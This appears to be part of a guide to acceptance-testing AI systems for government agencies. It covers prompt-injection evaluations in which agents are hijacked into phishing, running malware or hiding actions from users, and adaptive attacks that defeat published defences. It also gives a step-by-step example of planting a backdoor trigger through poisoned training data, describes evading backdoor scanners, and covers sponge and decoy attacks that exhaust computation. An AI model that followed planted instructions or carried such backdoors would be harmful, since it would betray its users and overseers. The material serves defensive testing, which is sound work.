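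A test of patches also needs a comparison. Testers can fly over the same truck with no patch, with the designed patch, and with an ordinary painted board of the same size. If the board hides the truck just as well, the model has a more basic weakness that an opponent can exploit without machine learning.

Simple tricks belong in the test because real attackers use them. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. US prosecutors later said a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me's checks as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

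### Robust accuracy and certificates

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right after an attacker has tried to make it fail by changing each one within a set limit. Suppose a model correctly labels 950 of 1,000 images, and an attack then makes it fail on 400 of those. Its ordinary accuracy is 95% and its measured robust accuracy is 55%. The true figure may be lower, since a better attack might fool the model on some of the remaining 550. Robust accuracy is meaningful only when reported with the limit, because almost any model can resist a small enough change.

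Robust accuracy is still well below ordinary accuracy, even on easy problems. The best models almost perfectly label the unaltered pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories. Bartoldson and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), raised the record for robust accuracy on this set from 71% to 74%, with changes to each pixel limited to about 3% of its range. They estimated that people would level off at around 90% on the same altered pictures, because some of the changes alter what a picture shows, so an agency shouldn't expect a model to reach 100%.

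Bartoldson and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard suite that runs four attacks in turn, three of which use gradients. Standard suites make models easier to compare and leave testers less room to choose weak settings. Much of the tooling that defence agencies can use comes from DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme. DARPA started it because existing defences protected only against attacks that their designers had chosen in advance. By 2021 GARD had produced Armory, a testbed that let researchers try their defences against known attacks and change the scenarios (DARPA, 2021). Armory drew its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free library that predates GARD and also covers poisoning, extraction and inference. GARD also used a public dataset of real-world patch attacks (Executive Gov, 2021). The Pentagon's AI office received GARD's technology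 in March 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

Some defences come with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer for a given input. The most scalable method is randomised smoothing, which labels many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a share $p$ of the copies get the winning label, the guarantee covers every change with a total size below

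$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and total size means the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. If $\sigma$ is 0.25 and 90% of the copies get the label "truck", $R$ is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. (In practice, testers estimate $p$ from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability.)

The guarantee covers only small changes. In a small photo with 150,528 pixel values, an attacker who changed every value equally could move each by only 0.0008 before leaving the guaranteed range. A patch that changed 3,000 values by 0.5 would have a total size of about 27, roughly 85 times the guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) certified correct answers on 49% of photos in ImageNet, a standard collection, for total changes up to 0.5. A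 supplier's claim of "certified robustness" may therefore be true but irrelevant to painted trucks. The agency must also run the smoothed version in the field, with many noisy copies of each image, which may be too slow for live video.

Most defences have no certificate, so the evidence for them is that attacks have failed, and such evidence has a poor record. NIST's taxonomy describes a history of researchers publishing defences they had tested against weak attacks, and others then breaking them. One team bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and another got around 13 defences by designing an attack for each. Both teams used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and builds the attack around it. An agency that buys a defended model should pay for adaptive attacks as well as a standard suite, because the supplier has probably already run the suite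 and fixed whatever it found.

### Tests for prompt injection

A tester checks for direct prompt injection by logging in as an ordinary user and trying to make the model break its operator's rules, for example by getting a police chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions. Testing for indirect injection only requires planting text in an email, web page or file that the model will read. The indirect test matters more for most agencies because far more people can send a document than can log in.

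Gradient methods work less well on text. One well-known attack uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to optimise a string of about 20 word fragments. Testers more often have a language model write possible injections, try them, keep the best and rewrite those. Others train the attacking model to improve with each success, or hire people skilled at writing injections.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which the US government published in January 2025, has a clear account of how to measure the results. CAISI, NIST's centre for AI testing, tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet using AgentDojo, a free set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich. Each scenario has a legitimate task from the user, such as summarising some emails, and a malicious task hidden in the data, such as sending files to a stranger. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious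 task.

The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the user tasks to develop new attacks against this model, and tested them on held-out tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. An agency that relied only on the first figure would have badly underestimated the risk.

Repeating an attack also matters because a language model can respond differently to the same text each time. CAISI tried five malicious tasks once each and then 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had had a 57% chance of working on each try, nearly all of them would have worked within 25 tries, so the model must have resisted some much more consistently than others. Even an attack with a 5% chance of working on each try has a 72% chance of working at least once in 25 independent tries.

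A buyer should ask for the success rate of each malicious task as well as the average, because tricking an agent into sending a harmless email is less serious than making it run a stranger's program. The test report should also state how often the agent finished the user's own task with and without an attack, since an agent can resist attacks just by stopping work whenever something looks odd.

### The evaluations of DeepSeek and GLM

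On 30 September 2025, CAISI released its evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones. CAISI gave agents based on the models ordinary user tasks in a simulated environment, along with malicious instructions meant to divert them. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents based on the American frontier models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

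A ratio alone doesn't tell a buyer how often an attack works. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for the American models. Even a 4% rate would be a serious problem for an agent that reads thousands of outside documents.

The evaluation also had a political purpose. The announcement quotes the US commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", and the tasks listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page include helping to ensure American dominance of international AI standards. A buyer should want to see the measurements confirmed elsewhere, though the political purpose is no reason to dismiss them.

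CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026, gave its next detailed hijacking results, this time for an open-weight model from another Chinese company. The evaluators used HijackEval, a private test in which agents work with invented emails, calendars and documents. They used separate practice scenarios to pick the best of 31 public attacks for each combination of model, malicious task and hiding place. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, so these results gave less support than earlier ones to the view that Chinese models are simply insecure.

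The evaluators then ran an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist the attacks for more rounds than the other open-weight models, but for fewer than the closed American ones. The second finding is less certain because it covers only one malicious task hidden in one type of data. The comparison also reflects more than the models themselves, because the evaluators left the American suppliers' extra safeguards on and added none to the open-weight models. An agency running open-weight models on its own servers might also add none, so the result is more useful to the police unit with its downloaded sorter, as long as the unit doesn't add its own filters.

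### Twelve defences that failed

Suppliers often respond to a bad injection result by adding a defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack suited to each defence, gave it plenty of computing power, and exceeded 90% success against most of the defences.

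| Type of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (three defences) | Marks or repeats the trusted instructions, or adds a protective prompt | Above 95% for all three |
| Training (three) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering (four) | Uses a separate detector to flag suspicious text | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
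| Secret checks (two) | Watches how the input affects a task hidden from the attacker | 95% for one; against the other, attackers made the model do a different task with over 80% accuracy |

Testing with a fixed set of attacks can make a model seem more resistant to prompt injection than it is. AgentDojo's standard attacks had a 2% success rate against one specially trained model, but the adaptive search raised it to 96%. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded in every scenario. On a subset where the two methods could be compared, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the participants succeeded in all of them.

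These are worst-case results. The attacks on filters used the filter's confidence score after each try, which the suspect in the police example would not see, though the suspect could download the same public filter and practise on it. Nasr and colleagues also warn that the numbers aren't comparable between defences, and they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. If a supplier offers "0% on a standard benchmark" as evidence for a defence, the agency should ask who tried to break that defence, and for how long.

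### Injection results in 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) analyses a large public competition in indirect injection run by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. In one scenario, an assistant marked an email about an important deadline as read and left it out of the summary, so the user saw nothing unusual.

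Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek V3.1 failed at least once in every scenario it faced, which partly supports CAISI's findings. Gemini did too, so agencies can't rely on a supplier's nationality instead of testing its model.

Opus 4.5 had the best result. Participants beat it in only one attempt in 200, but they found at least one successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios. Successes against all the models kept accumulating at a fairly steady rate, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. That seems too reassuring, since the rates average over beginners and failed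 experiments, and an expert with a few good attacks could do much better.

Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 and reran them on the other models, where they worked between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Testers should therefore start with attacks that have beaten strong models, because attacks collected from weak ones could make almost any good model look safe.

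Those models are now about a year old, and attackers have had practice since. Gray Swan has repeated the competition, with rounds as recent as August, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI reported in October that its newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. If OpenAI's attacks were typical of what an agency would face, about 29 of every 1,000 planted instructions would still work.

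Automated testing tools have trouble attacking the strongest models. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, found no successful attacks on frontier models. Both tools learn from successful attacks, so they had nothing to learn from. OpenAI has reportedly had more success with GPT-Red, an internal model that it trained for the purpose. When a published tool finds no successful attacks, the result may therefore reflect the tool's limits, and testers should show that the tool can successfully attack a comparable model before anyone relies on the result.

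A tool that finds thousands of attacks can mislead a buyer too. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo and two other universities ran the same two tools against a small model. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with methods neither had seen. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 difficult tasks, and the other failed in 11.

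The sample is small, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers suspect that the tools mostly reworded a few techniques. They built an alternative that rewards the attacking tool for finding new ones, and trained agents on the results. Off-the-shelf attacks then worked less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries still broke up to 10% of the difficult tasks. A test report should therefore count distinct techniques as well as successful attacks, and state how many tries each one had.

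Even the strongest models sometimes follow a planted instruction, so part of the test should assume that one has worked. For the police sorter, a tester can replace the model's output with a request for a name from the database. If the database returns the name and nobody gets an alert, the unit needs tighter permissions, even if the model did well against the planted instructions.

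## Testing for poisoning and backdoors

Unlike evasion and prompt injection, poisoning changes the model itself, so a tester has to look for damage that someone may have done years earlier, at a company the agency has never dealt with. The attacker's goal mostly determines how hard the damage is to find.

### Three kinds of damage

Poisoning that lowers a model's general accuracy is the easiest kind to catch, because an ordinary accuracy test usually shows it. The test should use documents that the agency's own staff have labelled and the supplier has never seen. If the model keeps learning from its inputs, testers can repeat the same test after every update and restore the last good version if the score drops.

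Targeted poisoning makes the model wrong about chosen inputs but not others. Suppose an attacker trains the document sorter to treat every message about one shipping company as junk. If 20 of the agency's 10,000 test documents mention the company, the attack lowers the accuracy score by at most 0.2 percentage points, too little to notice. Testers have to guess which people, companies and places an opponent might want to protect, and score the model separately on each.

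Poisoning can also bias a model towards one side. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) added a very small amount of text favouring one of two rivals, such as Boeing and Airbus, to the training data of small language models. The models became more likely to complete sentences in favour of that rival. Testers can check for this bias as Graf and colleagues did, by swapping the names in otherwise identical sentences.

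Backdoors are the hardest kind to find. Planting one in the document sorter might go like this:

1. The attacker picks a trigger that ordinary documents never contain, such as the reference number "KX-4471/b".
2. The attacker adds it to 90 urgent documents in the training data and labels them "junk".
3. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors on every example. The 90 documents look urgent apart from the reference number, so the model learns that the number means junk. It learns the normal rules from everything else.
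4. The agency tests the model on 10,000 documents. None contains the number, so the model does as well as a clean one.
5. Months later, the attacker puts the number in a real message, and the sorter throws it away.

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained language models on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 that taught them to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning just 90 of those 4,500 (2%) was enough to plant a backdoor that worked on more than 90% of prompts with the trigger, and the models behaved almost normally without it.

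Some poisoning attacks work without wrong labels, which a careful reviewer might spot. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes one such attack on a detector of malicious PDFs. The testers added a pattern of unusual features to some harmless files and kept their "harmless" labels. The detector learned to associate the pattern with harmless files, so an attacker could get malware past it by adding the pattern.

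Reese and colleagues describe backdoors that respond to a topic, such as computer science, rather than to an odd phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger was a set of short strings spread across a conversation, or fine-tuning itself (training the model further on a smaller set of examples), which is one more reason to retest a downloaded model after fine-tuning it.

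### Where an attacker can get in

| Entry point | What the attacker needs | What can reveal the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped web data | A way to post text on many pages | Data filters, if the text looks unusual; scans of the finished model |
| Labelling contractors | One dishonest worker or a stolen account | Second labels from someone else; a review of each worker's labels |
| Downloaded weights | The ability to publish an altered copy, or to alter the original | A comparison with the publisher's fingerprint, for altered copies only; scans |
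| Fine-tuning | Access to a small set of examples, or to the training computer | Inspection of the examples; a comparison with the model before fine-tuning |
| Retrieval store (documents that a model looks up as it works) | Permission to add or edit a document | Logs of who changed what; test queries |

Scanning a model's weights won't reveal a poisoned retrieval store because the poisoning doesn't change the weights. Attackers can also alter the weights directly, which can take little data. Reese and colleagues cite a method that planted a backdoor using only 15 clean examples and their poisoned versions, and that often worked nearly 100% of the time. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply fine-tuning data, though researchers have studied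 this route less than poisoning through the public web.

Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment on a web page would end up in training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. In simulations on stored copies of those pages, 71.9% of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the survivors passed the usual quality filters. Multiplying these three rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages would have to try roughly 190,000. An attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300, if the web crawler visited all of them.

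### The 250-document study

Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other organisations, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than the percentage of the training data they make up. Researchers used to measure poisoning by percentage, which made large models seem fairly safe because even 0.1% of their training data is an enormous amount of text.

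The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random places. A poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens (word fragments). The backdoor was harmless, intended only to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

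The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. One hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data.

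The same pattern held in two other tests. One backdoor made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Another, planted by fine-tuning, made a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected the attack.

The study doesn't show that 250 web pages are enough to take control of any model. Teaching a model to produce gibberish may be much easier than teaching it a behavior useful to an attacker. The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoors survived realistic post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

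### What happened after clean training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a dangerous behaviour through to the end of post-training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download a program from the attacker's website and run it.

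After all the clean training, the largest agent gave this command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the prompts with the trigger. The smaller agents did so on 51.9% and 13.1%. Before post-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

The trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which stood in for the target organisation's name. The attacker doesn't need to insert anything into the agent's input, because the victim's own folders supply the trigger. An agency should therefore run some tests with its real folder names, unit names and usernames, on an isolated copy.

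This attack needed far more than 250 documents. Poisoning 0.1% of the data took about 500,000 documents, and at the inclusion rate Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million web pages. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with a different trigger, a rare string of symbols. The agent then gave the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run.

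It's hard to predict whether later clean training will remove a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, training on clean examples of preferred answers switched off a backdoor planted by fine-tuning, but the same kind of training barely affected the one planted by Hu and colleagues. The backdoor from Hu and colleagues also survived better in larger models, while the slant that Graf and colleagues planted survived better in smaller ones. A supplier's statement that it post-trained a model on clean data is therefore weak evidence that the model is clean.

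### The tester's tools

| Tool | What testers do | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance checks | Trace who made and could change the data and weights; compare the file's fingerprint and the network's structure with the published ones | The supplier's records and the model file |
| Data inspection | Look for odd phrases, wrong labels and repeated patterns | The training data |
| Trigger reconstruction | Search for an input or output that gives a backdoor away | Usually the weights; for some methods, only the probabilities behind each answer |
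| Weight analysis | Look for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model | The weights, and usually similar models known to be clean or poisoned |
| Activation analysis | Record the model's internal activity as it runs and look for unusual patterns | The weights, and often examples of the trigger |
| Retraining comparison | Train new models on trusted data or on the suspect model's answers, and look for differences | Many answers or the weights, some clean data and computing power |

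Data inspection works best on small datasets. A reviewer who reads 500 of 24,500 fine-tuning examples at random has an 84% chance of seeing at least one of 90 poisoned ones, though they may not recognise it. If 250 of 260 million documents are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of seeing any. Software can scan every document, but it needs something to search for. Hu and colleagues wrote their most effective poison as ordinary prose, such as notes on a software update, which gives a filter little to detect.

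Trigger reconstruction resembles an evasion attack, but the tester looks for one pattern that works on many inputs. For an image model, the tester picks a label $t$ that an attacker might want and searches for the pattern $\Delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\Delta} \; \sum_{x} J(\theta, x + \Delta, t) + \lambda \lVert \Delta \rVert$$

The first term is small when the model labels most of the test images $t$ after the pattern is added. The second term penalises large patterns, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. If a tiny pattern makes a vehicle detector label almost every image "no vehicle", while every other label needs a pattern 20 times larger, there is good reason to suspect a backdoor.

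Finding a weak spot in a model doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor, because clean models have weak spots too. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans (trojan is their word for a backdoor). They form when a model learns a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, and they caused many false alarms. An opponent can also exploit a natural weakness, so testers should report it even if nobody planted it.

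Language models need a different search because there are too many possible trigger phrases to try. One scanner, BAIT, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence tends to finish it with high confidence once it has the first word, so BAIT tries every token in the model's vocabulary as a possible first word and checks whether the model continues with unusually high confidence.

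Activation analysis can work very well if the tester already knows the trigger. For TrojAI, researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of backdoored language models, and most could detect almost perfectly when the backdoor was active. An agency doesn't have the trigger to train with, and it can't count on the backdoor being in a separate part of the network. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoors which switch a model's language use many of the same components as the model's ordinary language processing.

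### What TrojAI found

TrojAI was a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, that began in 2020. Teams built detectors, and government testers ran them on hidden collections of clean and poisoned models. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a detector finds a random poisoned model more suspicious than a random clean one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, and these were its best scores in 17 rounds:

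| Models scanned | Rounds | Best AUC in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Smaller language models | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Object detectors | 2 | 0.93 and 0.96 |
| Agents navigating a simple grid | 2 | 1.00 in both |
| Android malware detectors | 1 | 0.99 |
| Detectors of hostile network traffic | 1 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

A detector with a score of 0.92 would give an official useful but inconclusive evidence about a single model. It might catch 85% of poisoned models and wrongly flag 15% of clean ones. If the official thought there was a 10% chance that the model had a backdoor, an alarm would raise that to 39% and a clean result would lower it to 2%.

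The perfect score on large language models should be interpreted even more cautiously. Those models had fixed triggers and outputs, and every backdoor had to work more than 95% of the time to qualify for the round. Researchers later took the four best detectors, which had each scored 1.00 in that round, and ran them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The worst detector did little better than guessing. However, in an earlier round with smaller question-answering models, weaker backdoors barely affected the scores. An opponent who can try an attack many times may well prefer an unreliable backdoor that is harder to find.

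Reese and colleagues are much more pessimistic about large language models than the scores suggest. They call these models a "security crisis" and consider traditional detection methods obsolete for them, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea. TrojAI didn't cover models above about seven billion parameters, reasoning models or agents based on language models. Weight analysis was fast and worked well on small models, but less well on larger ones. Detectors also tended to overfit to one round and then do poorly on the next kind of model. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining one team's detectors, so an agency should probably run more than one scanner.

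### Scanners released in 2026

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for models with published weights. The scanner relies on three signs of a backdoor. First, when a prompt contains the trigger, the model's attention (the mechanism that weighs each part of the input) fixes on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes much less random. Second, a backdoored model tends to repeat fragments of its poisoned training data, sometimes including the trigger, when prompted with only the special tokens that mark out a conversation. Third, parts of a trigger often activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

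Microsoft tested the scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reported a low false-alarm rate but gave no figure. The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. Writing insecure code is a more varied behaviour, and in six models that had learned it, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

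The scanner may struggle when the trigger is an idea. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to people who sound obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. The researchers generated 512 short texts from the poisoned model to see whether it would leak its training data, and only one was related to the backdoor. Their own method ranked that text second, but the text wouldn't have set off the backdoor. It might still give testers a useful hint if they had time to follow up several strange leads.

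*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to read a backdoor's trigger from the weights without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, the top-ranked candidate in the whole vocabulary was part of the real trigger. Khilar then trained eight models with a penalty meant to hide this sign of the trigger, and the trigger no longer came first in the overall ranking. Scanners are public, so a capable attacker can check a poisoned model against all of them before releasing it.

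### Backdoors that no test can find

Better scanners won't solve the whole problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. One of the paper's constructions uses digital signatures, which software companies also use to show that an update is genuine. Anyone can check a signature, but only someone with a secret key can produce a valid one.

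The attacker starts with a clean model $f$ and releases a modified version:

$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's chosen output} & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature} \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The signature can be hidden in small details of the input. A tester would have to find an input with a valid signature to notice any difference between the two models, which means forging one. Cryptographers assume that nobody can do this in a feasible amount of time without the key. If each guess had a one in $2^{128}$ chance of being right, a tester who tried a billion inputs a second would typically need about $10^{22}$ years.

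This result applies to black-box testing. A tester with the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures. But for one simple type of model, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can hide a backdoor even from someone who has the weights and all the training data. These models pass inputs through a set of random features and learn only how to combine the results. The attacker tampers with the random numbers in a way that still looks random. The proof doesn't cover the large networks that agencies usually buy. However, later researchers built cryptographic checks into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most language models, to stop testers from triggering the backdoor even if they have the weights.

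The attacker needs considerable control to do any of this. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that someone who can only supply poisoned labels can't plant a backdoor with this kind of protection. If the model can learn to recognise triggers by training on the attacker's examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn to recognise them too. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the model.

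In tests on four language models, the attacker's model applied a simple secret rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender recovered the rule with 85% to 93% accuracy. With a much harder rule, neither did better than guessing. But the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and an agency testing a new model usually has none. The proof also does not cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key.

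A model's provenance therefore matters most for the backdoors that testing is least likely to find. The cryptographic attacks require control of the training process or the weights, so the agency should ask who had that control, who else had access, and whether anyone kept records. Testing can't replace those answers. Good provenance doesn't rule out poisoned data from the web, because an honest developer may have scraped it by accident, but scans have a better chance of finding that kind of backdoor.

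An agency could also try to remove a backdoor without finding it first. Kaneko cites a 2025 paper by Goldwasser and others on defences of this kind, which the undetectability result doesn't rule out. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers plant eight backdoors in language models, remove one at a time, and measure the effect on the rest. If removing a known backdoor weakened unknown ones, an agency could plant its own and train it away to weaken any others in the model.

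Reese and colleagues consider the complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem. Existing methods can weaken a backdoor, but nobody can be certain that it is gone, and crude ones damage the model's normal abilities. If the original backdoor was undetectable, the agency can't test whether the removal worked and would have to rely on a proof that the method works.

### What an acceptance test can support

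An agency can learn quite a lot about a model it didn't train in the ten person-days that the police unit set aside for its backdoor search. It can first test its scanners. One tester plants 30 different backdoors in copies of the sorter, including some that are unreliable and some triggered by ordinary words, and the others scan for them. If they find all 30, the unit can be 95% confident that the scanners catch at least 90% of backdoors like those.

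The testers then scan the real model, compare its structure with the published design, and run it with the unit's own names and folders. An honest report might read: "The file matches the publisher's release. Scanners that found 27 of 30 planted backdoors found none in it." The report shouldn't state that the model has no backdoor, because no test available to the unit could prove that.

This is fairly good evidence if the unit's main worry is a careless publisher or a criminal who posts poisoned web pages. It is poor evidence if the publisher might be working for a hostile state, since such a publisher could have controlled every stage of training. The unit could choose a publisher it trusts more, or limit what the model can do if a backdoor activates. Hu and colleagues recommend isolating an agent, giving it as few permissions as possible, and requiring a person to approve risky commands.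 These controls don't depend on knowing the trigger. They would help protect the unit's case database, but they wouldn't stop a backdoored model from marking an important document as irrelevant.

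## Testing for attacks on availability

Attacks on availability are easier to measure than poisoning because people usually notice when a model stops answering or takes too long to be useful, while a backdoor can stay hidden for years. The harder task is anticipating all the ways a system can become unusable, some of which don't involve an attacker.

### Floods, sponges and decoys

The simplest attack is to flood a system with more requests than it can process. Any online service faces this risk, so the agency's ordinary security team will know how to test for it. Limiting requests per user helps against floods, but much less against an attacker whose requests each take a lot of computation.

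In 2020, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, which are inputs designed to make a model use more time or energy. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) explains that these attacks work because two inputs of the same size can take very different amounts of time and energy to process. In many image networks, a neuron outputs zero when the sum of its inputs is negative, and some chips save work by skipping the zeros. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) describes how an attacker can search for an image that produces fewer zeros, so the chip must do more operations. With language models, the attacker mostly tries to make the model process or generate more tokens.

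*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) reports that researchers in the original study increased energy use and delay by roughly 30 times on language models whose weights they could access. They also attacked a commercial translation service without access to its weights, slowing its response to a single input from about a millisecond to several seconds.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are more exposed because the number of steps varies widely with the input. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) uses a trained model to write prompts that cause very long reasoning. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that these prompts produced 18,759 tokens on average, six to seven times as many as ordinary queries. Two of the prompts kept the public web version of DeepSeek-R1 reasoning, one for more than ten minutes and the other for more than thirteen.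 The police unit's test plan allows a file to block the sorter's queue for two minutes at most.

An attacker can make a model waste computation without logging in. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid decoy problems, such as logic puzzles, in material that a model reads while answering someone else's question. The model worked through the decoy, then answered the question correctly without mentioning the decoy. Reasoning tokens rose 13-fold on one set of factual questions and 46-fold on another. Decoys in files that coding agents read increased them up to 17-fold.

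These multiples depend partly on how little reasoning the original question needed, so a test report should also give the number of tokens. People are bad at guessing which decoys will use many tokens. Three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 tokens on Sudoku puzzles, but 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Testers should therefore try several kinds of decoy on the model the agency will use.

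### Loops, budgets and refusals

A cap on the length of each answer limits the damage from a decoy, but an agent can still make many short calls to its tools. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes malicious tool messages that keep an agent calling tools over many turns while it still completes its task. Accurate messages can also prolong a task. In an example from *OverServe* (2026), a tool correctly reported two version counters while updates continued in the background. The agent made 42 tool calls, 38 of them to check the status. *OverServe* gives the amplification as 8.4 times, which implies about five calls in a normal run. An agent therefore needs a limit on the whole task as well as on each answer.

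Researchers have less evidence from systems in real use. *Clawdrain* (2026) identifies this gap for attacks through third-party "skills", packages of instructions that users add to an agent. An agency that allows skills should test the agent with them installed.

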